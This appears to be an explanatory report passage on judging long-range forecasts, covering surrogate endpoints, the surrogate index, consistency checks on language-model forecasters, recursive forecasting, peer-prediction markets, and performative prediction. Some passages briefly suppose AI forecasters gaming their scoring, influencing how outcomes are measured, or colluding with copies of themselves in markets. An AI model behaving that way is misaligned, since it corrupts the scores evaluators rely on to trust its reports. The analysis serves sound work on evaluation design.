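In both groups, patients with many premature beats are more likely to die, and the drug leaves most patients with few of them. Based on the placebo group's death rates, the drug should cut deaths from 44 to 26 (800 × 2% + 200 × 5%). Instead there are 68, because the drug also kills people in a way that the count of premature beats does not reflect. Prentice's criterion fails because patients with few premature beats have a 2% death rate on placebo and 6% on the drug.

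*Criteria for surrogate end points* calls this reversal the surrogate paradox. It can occur even when the surrogate correlates perfectly with the late outcome within each treatment group, as *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) points out. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that proposed surrogates in cancer usually predict how individual patients will do, but less often predict whether a treatment will help.

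A surrogate can also be valid for one comparison but not for another. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Even for a single purpose, a good surrogate can be hard to define. If "advanced breast cancer" is to stand in for death in a screening trial, the definition must be broad enough that women outside it rarely die of the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk of dying from it whether or not they had screening.

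### The surrogate index

One early measurement rarely captures everything that a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several:

1. Take an old cohort with known early and late outcomes, and fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones.
2. Apply the model to everyone in a new experiment, where only the early outcomes are known. Each person's predicted late outcome is their surrogate index.
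3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

The method rests on three assumptions. First, only the recorded background variables may influence both who receives the treatment and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the early outcomes together must satisfy Prentice's criterion. Third, people with the same early outcomes and background must have the same expected late outcome in the old cohort as in the new experiment. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

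The researchers tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. A randomized trial in Riverside had followed people for nine years, and the programme had raised their average employment rate over that time by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside the later Riverside results, fitted an index on 13,725 people at three other sites, and tried to recover the 6.4-point effect.

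| Early data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Assuming that the early effect would last gives an estimate nearly double the true figure, because the programme's benefit faded. Technology companies often make a similar assumption. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that some use the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect.

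The index was accurate with six quarters of data, but the researchers could choose that cut-off because they already knew the late outcome. The nine-year average also includes those six quarters, so part of the late outcome was already in the data. The researchers also checked comparability and found that it did not hold, because people in Riverside had slightly lower later employment than people elsewhere with the same early record. If that gap was the same for everyone, it would cancel out in step 3, which may be why the estimate was still accurate. Without Prentice's criterion, the six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

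### How the index did in nine long trials

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated this kind of test on nine randomized trials in development economics, including trials of cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya. They predicted the final results from earlier surveys and compared the predictions with the actual results, which came 5 to 20 years after treatment.

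The index underestimated the treatment effects by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, roughly half of the average true effect of 0.105. All five ways of fitting the index gave underestimates. Bernard and colleagues suggest that the surveys missed some of the ways the treatments helped, and that the models pulled their predictions towards the average. The test was also fairly easy, because the old cohort was the control group of the same trial.

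Standard errors based on predicted late outcomes were only 52% as large as those based on actual ones. When an estimate is biased, this produces a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number. The correlation between predicted and actual late outcomes in the old cohort ranged from 0.016 to 0.92 across the tests and had no detectable relation to the bias. A model can predict who will earn more at 30 without capturing the treatment's effect.

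The researchers suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That may be safe for similar trials, but not in general. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) argues that the index overestimates long-term effects when an unrecorded factor affects both early and late outcomes.

In a follow-up analysis, the research organization Rethink Priorities used eight of the trials to measure how the error grows with the time between the early data and the late outcome. After correcting for the average bias, it estimated that the squared error rises by 0.0009 a year, with a 95% interval from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are compatible with no growth. But the central estimate implies a squared error of 0.018 at 20 years, or a typical error of about 0.13 standard deviations, which is larger than the average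 effect. Only one of the eight trials lasted more than 12 years. Researchers may also be more likely to follow up trials whose early effects look lasting, and the late outcomes of those trials are easier to predict.

An imperfect index can still be useful for making many small decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study at Netflix, concluded that running more short experiments was probably worth the loss of reliability. A buyer who wants to know whether one particular AI can predict late outcomes doesn't make enough decisions for the errors to average out.

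### Scoring forecasters on a surrogate

Suppose that evaluators want to compare an AI's probability *p*₁ with a comparator's *p*₂ before they know the late outcome *Y*, which will be 1 or 0. The difference between the two Brier scores on one claim is:

(*p*₁ − *Y*)² − (*p*₂ − *Y*)² = *p*₁² − *p*₂² − 2(*p*₁ − *p*₂)*Y*

The *Y*² terms cancel, so the outcome matters only through the last term. Evaluators can replace *Y* there with *r*, the rate of the late outcome among old cases with the same early result. This changes the difference by:

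2(*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*Y* − *r*)

If, among claims with the same early result, the forecasts give no further information about the late outcome, the change averages zero and the surrogate gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in scores. This is Prentice's criterion with forecasts in place of treatments.

The condition fails when the AI's predictions reflect something that the early result does not. Among claims with the same early result, the AI then gives higher probabilities to those that later come true. *Y* − *r* therefore tends to have the same sign as *p*₁ − *p*₂, so their product is positive on average and the AI looks worse than it is. If the comparator's predictions reflect something extra instead, the AI looks better than it is.

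### Judging research ideas by early citations

In a hypothetical cohort of old papers, 35% of those well cited within two years and 10% of the others were influential after ten years. If 400 of 1,000 new papers are well cited within two years and the same rates hold, 140 of those 400 and 60 of the other 600 will be influential after ten years, or 200 in total.

Suppose an AI gives each of its 400 picks from 1,000 papers a 35% chance of becoming influential, and each of the other 600 a 10% chance. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since 140 of its picks and 60 of the others become influential. The quality it recognizes is unrelated to early popularity, so 160 of its picks (40%) are well cited early on, the same share as among the others. Among the papers with few early citations, 48 of the AI's 240 picks (20%) become influential, compared with 12 of the other 360 (about 3%).

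The table compares this AI with three other forecasters. The range in the third column shows how good or bad the true score could be, given the early citations.

| Forecaster | Brier score estimated from early citations | Possible range of true scores | True score after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 20% for every paper | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Says 35% for the 400 papers that will be well cited, 10% for the rest | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
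| The AI: says 35% for its 400 picks, 10% for the rest | 0.175 | 0.115 to 0.215 | 0.145 |
| Says 90% for 500 random papers, 10% for the rest | 0.410 | 0.250 to 0.570 | 0.410 |

The AI is as accurate as the forecaster who predicts citations, but scoring by early citations makes it look worse than someone who always predicts 20%. Testing more papers would make evaluators more confident in this wrong result. An AI that only predicts early citations saves its users a two-year wait. One that finds good ideas other scientists initially ignore could be worth much more, but it would do badly on this test.

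It would be worse to treat the early result as if it were the late one, by coding every well-cited paper as 1 and every other paper as 0. A forecaster who said 100% for the 400 well-cited papers and zero for the rest would then get a perfect score, although its true score would be 0.320. (*Proof of Time* asks directly about citations only a few months after publication.)

Developers who use early citations to choose between models could also end up with one that predicts which papers will be fashionable. Athey and colleagues describe a similar problem with clickbait. In past data, clicks predicted sales because people who clicked on informative advertisements often bought the product, but clickbait attracts clicks without increasing sales. The researchers suggest adding a second signal, such as time spent on the seller's website. For papers, evaluators could record whether other laboratories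 have reproduced the result or built on the method. Adding such signals makes the condition more plausible if they reflect what the AI is supposed to detect.

Evaluators can test the condition on old papers by checking whether the AI's forecasts still help to predict influence after controlling for early citations. The test requires forecasts from a model with no information about which papers succeeded. A pass applies only to the AI tested, because another AI's forecasts might depend on different features of the papers.

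The old rates also have to be right. If papers now collect citations faster than they did ten years ago, ten early citations mean less than they used to. Suppose *r* is 5 percentage points too high for every paper, and the AI's forecasts are on average 10 points higher than the comparator's. The error then favors the AI by 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01, which is as large as the difference the 1,800-claim drug test could detect. A constant error like this would have cancelled out in the job-training study.

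### Which forecasters a surrogate can reject

If the old rates still hold, early results can rule out some forecasters even when the forecasts contain extra information. The simplest check is to compare expected totals. Evaluators expect 200 influential papers, whichever ones those are. The last forecaster in the table expects 500 × 90% + 500 × 10% = 500, so its probabilities are far too high on average.

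A more general check assumes the outcomes most favorable to the AI. Evaluators know roughly how many papers in each citation group will be influential, but not which ones. They can assign those successes to the papers where the AI's probability exceeds the comparator's by the most, then calculate both scores. If the AI still scores worse, it would also score worse under any other assignment of the same number of successes to each group.

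The forecaster who says 90% for 500 papers does best if all 200 influential papers are among them. Its score would then be (200 × 0.1² + 300 × 0.9² + 500 × 0.1²) ÷ 1,000 = 0.250, much worse than the 0.160 of someone who says 20% every time, so evaluators can reject this forecaster after two years. If the gap were smaller, they would also have to allow for uncertainty in the old rates. The AI's possible scores run from 0.115 to 0.215, on both sides of 0.160, so evaluators have to wait for the late outcomes to judge it.

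## Checking forecasts before any outcome is known

Even surrogate outcomes take months or years. On the day an AI makes its forecasts, evaluators can only check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other, whether they match other forecasters' predictions, and how accurate the AI would be if its confidence were justified. Evaluators can identify a bad forecaster this way within hours, but they need some real outcomes to show that a forecaster is good.

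### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that a drug trial will fail and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it will not. If it were willing to bet at those odds, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the trial fails and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It would then have spent $1.10 on two tickets that together return $1 whatever happens, a loss of 10 cents.

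The contradiction also worsens the AI's Brier score. If the trial fails, its two squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41, and if the trial succeeds, they add up to 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61. Forecasts of 55% for failure and 45% for success would have given 0.405 and 0.605, which is 0.005 better either way. Evaluators therefore know that the AI could have done better before they know the trial's result. But 0.005 is a tiny part of the total error, and the rest depends on the outcome.

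Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into an automated test. A language model takes ordinary forecasting questions and writes logically related ones, and the forecaster answers each separately. The test then measures the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose prices start at the forecaster's probabilities. For a probability *p* of an event and *n* of its negation, the guaranteed profit is:

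profit = −2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *n*)) + √((1 − *p*)*n*)]

For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, this measure comes to about 0.01, which the researchers use as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also 0.1 away from 1, it comes to 0.057. The second value is higher because an error of a few percentage points matters more near zero, where it can put the odds off by a factor of ten.

The researchers tested forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 242 questions written by people for Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 generated by a model from news articles, all about events after the models' training cutoffs. The table shows how closely each forecaster's inconsistency correlated with its Brier score, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

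| Check | What must hold | Correlation, human-written questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of conditions | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
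| All ten checks together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The simplest check, negation, is unreliable because more consistent forecasters were less accurate on the news questions. For the two checks on conditional probabilities, consistency correlated strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions and under a second measure of inconsistency, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why they stood out among the ten checks.

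Part of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks. The second measure of inconsistency had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66. The study therefore shows that consistency can separate weak models from strong ones, but not that it can identify the more accurate of two similar models.

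Even good models contradict themselves often. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the human-written questions.

The checks don't need outcomes, so they can be run at any horizon. Paleka and colleagues also released 900 questions with a deadline of 1 January 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, along with 3,000 checks built from them. A GPT-4o forecaster failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the condition checks, but only 7% of the consequence checks. Nobody yet knows whether consistency correlates with accuracy at a horizon of three years, since the reported correlations come from questions that resolved within months. Testing this will require recording several models' forecasts on these questions before they resolve.

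A forecaster can also be consistent but wrong. One that gives 50% for every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. One that is wrong about how a drug target works can give perfectly consistent probabilities for every trial of every drug in the class, all of them far too optimistic.

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. If a developer trains a model to pass these consistency checks, passing them will no longer be much evidence of the model's accuracy.

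### Forecasting the next forecast

A model trained on graders' opinions may learn to argue well instead of being accurate. For long-range questions, developers often have only those opinions to train on, because they usually reward a model soon after it answers and can use real outcomes only for questions that resolve within, say, a month. In April 2026, the AI safety organization Redwood Research published Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, which proposes replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. The example below is a presidential election on 7 November, which the candidate wins. The probabilities are invented.

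| Date | What the model forecasts | Answer | Scored against | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What it will say on 7 September about its October forecast | 55% | The September answer | 0.0025 |
| 7 September | What it will say on 7 October | 60% | The October answer | 0.01 |
| 7 October | Whether the candidate will win | 70% | The result | 0.09 |

Every answer gets a score within about a month, yet the best strategy at each step is to give an honest probability that the candidate will win. In October, this follows from the Brier score, as shown earlier. In September, suppose the model assigns equal probability to new polls moving its October forecast to 80% or to 40%. Answering with the average, 60%, minimizes the expected squared error, and 60% is also the model's own probability of a win. By the same reasoning, an honest answer is also best in August.

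Temporal-difference learning, a standard way of training systems that act over many steps, uses the same idea. Its update rule is:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the current estimate, *V*(*s*′) the estimate one step later, *r* any reward received in between, *γ* a discount on later rewards, and *α* the size of the correction. Before the election there is no reward from real outcomes, and the example uses no discount, so *r* = 0 and *γ* = 1. The August forecast therefore moves a fraction *α* of the way towards the September one. With *α* = 0.1, it would go from 55% to 55.5%. Temporal-difference learning is meant to teach a system to predict. Arun instead wants to get good forecasts from a model that can already make them, partly by explaining the scoring to it in advance.

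The whole chain depends on the last step, because if an AI can influence how people measure the outcome, every earlier forecast will predict that measurement instead of the truth. Arun gives the example of asking which technique for detecting misaligned AI will prove most effective, and scoring the answer on test models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. The best-scoring answer is then the technique that works best on those test models, even if it misses real cases. The forecasts also must not affect the event (see the next section). And the model has to believe that the developers will carry out the scoring. A model that thinks the question is a test with no consequences has no reason to change its behaviour, so developers would need a record of doing the scoring they promise.

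Biases can build up along the chain. If the model adds 2 points of optimism at each step and predicts that its later answers will include the same bias, the October forecast is 2 points too high, the September one 4 and the August one 6. A six-year drug-trial forecast with monthly steps would have 72 links, and even half a point per link would add up to 36 points. Arun expects training to correct this, because developers can see the error at each link. They could also correct the last link early by using other trials that are only a month from their results.

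The post reports no experiments. Even if the method works for training or motivating a model, the early scores give evaluators only weak evidence, since a model that answered 20% every month would predict its later forecasts perfectly. Revisions to the forecasts are a little more informative. If an AI's forecasts for 1,000 unrelated trials rise by an average of one percentage point every month, the first ones were too low by the standard of its later forecasts, and evaluators can see that years before the trials end.

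### Training on outcomes that have already arrived

Developers can avoid the chain by training only on questions whose real outcomes are known. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Future-as-Label* with Qwen3-32B, an open model. They generated questions from news published before a given date and showed the model no later news. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news to determine what had happened. For each of 5,120 training questions, Qwen wrote four forecasts with its reasoning, and the training reinforced those that scored better than the average of the four.

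The training questions had index dates up to January 2025, and the test questions had later ones. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

| Model | Brier score, 293 Metaculus questions | Calibration error | Brier score, 500 generated questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
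| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The improvement is large, but the untrained model had done barely better than always saying 50%. Turtel and colleagues compared the trained model with other versions of Qwen, not with a base rate. If 23% or fewer of the Metaculus questions ended in "yes", always giving that percentage would have at least matched the trained model's 0.179. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning how often such events happen, which is useful but much easier than predicting which ones will happen.

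Turtel and colleagues used forecast horizons ranging from days to several weeks. Longer horizons are difficult because, to avoid leakage, the researchers used only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training on six-year outcomes this way would require a model at least six years old. The method therefore gives solid feedback on near-term forecasts, but whether the skill carries over to distant outcomes is untested. Recursive forecasting can reach distant outcomes, but most of its feedback comes from the model itself.

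### Scoring forecasters against each other

Evaluators can also compare a forecast with other people's forecasts. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a hobbyist's survey of ways to test a forecasting bot, chooses agreement with the crowd as its main measure because it is instant and cheap. As with grading by experts, a bot that copies the crowd gets the best possible score, and any forecast that improves on the crowd's is marked down as a mistake. The survey acknowledges this limitation.

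More elaborate methods try to reward honesty even when nobody will ever learn the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, two separate groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question, and each forecaster's score depends on how closely they predict the other group's median. Because the groups can't communicate, a forecaster's natural guess at the other group's answer is whatever the evidence supports. The method fails when a forecaster has private information. Someone who has heard from a colleague that a trial is going badly may believe it has a 90% chance of failing, but will score better by saying 40% if that is what the other group will say.

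Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) scores answers before any outcome is known by rewarding those that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Respondents say whether they think, for example, that a research idea will matter, and also predict how others will answer. If 40% say yes but the typical prediction was 25%, each yes scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47 and each no scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. Respondents also score higher for predicting the shares accurately. People who hold an opinion have one more reason than others to think it is common, because they hold it themselves. They should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate its share, which makes their true opinion the best answer.

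Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version for probabilities. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for moving the market's forecast closer to the final one. If *r* is the final probability, a forecaster who moves the market from *q*₀ to *q*₁ receives:

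payment = *r* ln(*q*₁ ÷ *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln[(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)]

Moving the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%.

Truthful answers form an equilibrium here, meaning nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. As in recursive forecasting, the final forecaster will know everything an earlier one revealed and more, so an honest forecaster's best prediction of the final forecast is their own probability. A forecaster could exaggerate to pull the final forecast toward their own, but the effect becomes negligible if enough independent information arrives afterwards.

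That argument assumes that forecasters share the same starting beliefs and that, once the outcome is given, their pieces of information are independent. AI systems trained on much the same text will often break the second assumption. Suppose a market of such systems puts a trial's chance of failure at 20% because they have all learned from the same overoptimistic papers, and one system has good grounds for saying 60%. If the final forecast is still 20%, that system loses 0.33 by moving the market to 60% and nothing by repeating 20%, so the payments favor repeating the shared error.

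Systems that can coordinate are a bigger problem. In Srinivasan and colleagues' design, forecasters who all repeat the same number receive nothing, which discourages the simplest form of collusion. But if the first forecaster moves the market from 50% to 99% and everyone after it agrees, the first receives 0.64 even if no one has looked at the evidence. Copies of one model might collude this way without communicating, because they would tend to reason the same way.

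There is little evidence on how well these methods work, even with people. Srinivasan and colleagues say that experiments on related methods are few and their results mixed, and they call for experiments to test their own design. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which got 75% of the outcomes right. The organizers had paid traders based on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The review points out that this does not support self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments.

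In *SAVE 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose scoring claims about events as late as 2050 with peer prediction and other methods. They would label these scores as provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts. This separation is essential if many of the forecasters are AI systems.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Banks and hospitals already have to monitor models whose predictions can't be checked right away. A lender may wait months to learn who defaults, but in the meantime it can estimate its model's accuracy from the model's confidence in each prediction. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 loans, with 90% confidence in 600 of its predictions and 70% in the other 400. If it is calibrated, about 540 + 280 = 820 predictions will be right, an accuracy of 82%. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance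 in Model Monitoring*, prove that a calibrated model's average confidence is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. They also show how to calculate a confidence interval, which here would run from about 80% to 84%.

The estimate is reliable only if the forecaster is well calibrated. The overconfident forecaster in the first section had an average confidence of 90% but was right about only eight of its ten patients. Its stated probabilities implied a Brier score of 0.09, but its actual score was 0.17. For a new kind of long-range claim, nobody has tested the forecaster's calibration yet.

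Average confidence is a worse guide to a model's performance when the outcome is rare, because the common class dominates the average. That average can be high even if the model misses every case of the rare outcome. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore corrects the confidence separately for each class in medical images.

Calibration can also fail when the inputs change. Suppose 80% of a lender's past applicants had salaries and 20% were self-employed, and its model predicted correctly for 90% of the salaried applicants and 70% of the self-employed, or 86% overall. If half of this month's applicants are self-employed, the lender should expect 80% of the predictions to be correct. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of adjustment. Its method trains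 a second model to tell old inputs from new ones, gives more weight to the old cases that look like new ones, and recalibrates the original model's confidence on the weighted cases.

A test of the method covered 959 combinations of US census data and prediction models, using labels from 2016 to estimate accuracy in 2017 and 2018. The average error was 0.97 times the chance variation expected in a batch of 2,000 cases. It was 1.62 times that variation when accuracy was assumed not to have changed, and 1.08 times when calibrated confidence was used without the weighting, so most of the improvement came from using calibrated confidence. The method needs old cases that resemble the new ones and works best with few input variables, so it is poorly suited to scans or long documents.

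### The change that these estimates cannot detect

The adjustment assumes that people with the same inputs still have the same chance of the outcome. If a recession leaves the model right about only half of the self-employed applicants, its accuracy in the mixed group falls to 70%. But the applications look the same as before, so the estimate stays at 80%. Statisticians call a change in the chance of the outcome for the same inputs concept shift, as opposed to covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes.

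*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested monitoring on 590,540 online card payments. The monitors detected every simulated change that altered the inputs. Solozobov then relabelled fraudulent payments as legitimate until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%, leaving the inputs unchanged. The monitors' readings were exactly the same as on the original data, and could not have changed, because they used only the inputs and the model's outputs. Real fraudsters exploit the same weakness by making fraud look like ordinary spending.

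Even when the inputs do change, they may not reveal what happened to accuracy. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness from a single sign, and that in the past the figures for 1,000 patients were:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 80 | 90 |
| Sign absent | 20 | 810 |

The model made 110 errors, or 11%. Suppose the share of patients with the sign then rises from 17% to 31%. If the sign still means the same risk of illness, the error rate is now about 18%, mostly because of extra false alarms. If instead the illness has spread to 30% of patients, and the sign is as common as before among the ill and among the healthy, the error rate is 13%. The model's inputs are identical in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) gives the general result that no method can estimate the error rate correctly in both cases unless someone knows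 what kind of change has occurred.

The population stability index, a common check in finance, would not trigger a warning in either case. It adds up, over all categories, the change in each category's share times the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. Here it is 0.11, and Solozobov reports that companies typically treat only values above 0.2 as significant.

Developers have also started using confidence-based estimates for AI safety. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies one to classifiers that screen for unsafe content and warns that the guarantee holds "within calibration, not through drift".

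A small random sample of real outcomes can correct the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that uses a model to fill in the missing labels, then measures how far off they are on the labelled sample. If the filled-in labels give an error rate of 11% both among all patients and in the sample, but the real rate in the sample is 16%, the method adds the 5-point difference and reports 16%. This estimate is more precise than one based on the sample alone if the filled-in labels are fairly accurate.

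The sample has to come from current cases, since older ones would not show a recent change. A hospital can sometimes get labels for these cases early by ordering biopsies or extra scans for randomly chosen patients. But nobody can get the label in 2027 for a trial that will report in 2033.

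## Evaluating predictions that change the outcome

The tests described so far assume that a prediction doesn't affect the outcome, which stops being true once people act on it. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of a heart attack, so 200 would have one without treatment. Their doctors see the predictions and prescribe a drug that halves the risk. Only 100 patients then have heart attacks, and the model appears to overstate the risk twofold. Its Brier score is 0.100, worse than the 0.090 of a model that wrongly predicted 10%.

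The model's ranking also appears to get worse. With another 1,000 untreated patients at 5% risk, treating the high-risk patients lowers the AUC from 0.67 to 0.59. If the drug had cut the high-risk patients' risk to 5%, the AUC would be 0.50, the same as guessing.

This is a self-defeating prediction. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that a model will appear to degrade faster when it works well and prompts effective treatment. They warn that refitting the model to new data may not be the best response. In the example, a refitted model would give the first group a 10% risk. Doctors who treat only patients above 15% would then stop prescribing the drug, and the other 100 heart attacks would return. Lenert and colleagues recommend including the treatment in the model, so that it can give a risk of 20% without the drug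 and 10% with it.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

A prediction can also make itself come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help. The figures below are invented.

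| Tumour | Patients | Alive at six months when everyone had radiotherapy | Alive at six months when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 300 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Fast-growing | 500 | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |

Another 100 patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. The model's poor calibration is a clue, since it predicted 40% survival for the second group and only 20% survived. But someone who mistook this for an ordinary error would refit the model to predict 20%. The new model would be well calibrated and would make withholding treatment look even more sensible.

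van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or the changes made no difference. (It could still be useful for something else, such as planning how many beds a hospital needs.) Their proof covers a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In that case, a change in the AUC shows whether the model helped, but the same change can mean opposite things:

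| Whom the hospital treats with the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

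Most hospitals already treat some patients and not others, so they can't look up which case applies to them. But a hospital that withdraws any model whose AUC falls could withdraw one that is saving lives.

### Which outcome the prediction is about

The protocol has to state what people are assumed to do after the prediction. Suppose that, without the model, doctors would have given the heart drug to half of the 1,000 patients, chosen more or less at random. There are then three correct answers to the question of how high the risk is:

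| Outcome to predict | Correct risk | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody receives the drug | 20% | Deciding whether to treat |
| If everybody receives the drug | 10% | Comparing the drug with other treatments |
| Under current practice | 15% | Planning staff and beds |

A model trained on ordinary hospital records predicts a patient's risk under current practice. That can mislead a doctor, since the risk may look low only because doctors usually treat such patients. Current practice also changes when the hospital starts using the model, so *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates outcomes without the model from outcomes with it.

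### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In one example, a bank's model predicts that a borrower will default, so the bank charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which makes a default more likely.

An ordinary test measures a model's average error on a fixed set of cases. Here the cases depend on the model, so the theory defines the performative risk as:

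PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) over cases *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

*θ* stands for the model's settings, and ℓ is the error on one case, such as the squared error. *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on the model's predictions. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the outcomes that result from its own use, so retraining on those outcomes would leave it unchanged.

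A version of the paper's coin-flip example shows that these properties are different. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening if the forecast is 50%, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by 2 points.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of the event | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| 62.5% (stable) | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| 66.7% (optimal) | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

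The earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumed that the forecast doesn't affect the event. When it does, the forecaster with the best score exaggerates, because exaggerating can push the event towards certainty, and near-certain events are easier to predict.

A stable model may not be good for anyone either. The bank's model could end up predicting a default rate that is correct only because of the interest rates the bank charges in response.

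### Hiding the predictions

The simplest remedy is to seal the predictions until the outcomes arrive, with a published hash to prove that nobody has changed them. Hospitals can do something similar on a larger scale with silent tests (also called silent deployment or shadow mode), which keep the AI's output from clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a children's hospital that silently ran a length-of-stay model on 1,052 admissions over six months.

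*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that silent deployment shows how accurate a model is on a hospital's own patients, whether it does worse for some groups, and how many alerts staff should expect. But it can't show whether the alerts would improve anyone's health. It also measures outcomes under doctors' current practice. If half of the patients in the heart-attack example would have received the drug anyway, a model that correctly puts the untreated risk at 20% would seem to overestimate the risk in a silent test.

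*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for these trials. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, the CANAIRI project is developing guidelines, and its leader would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

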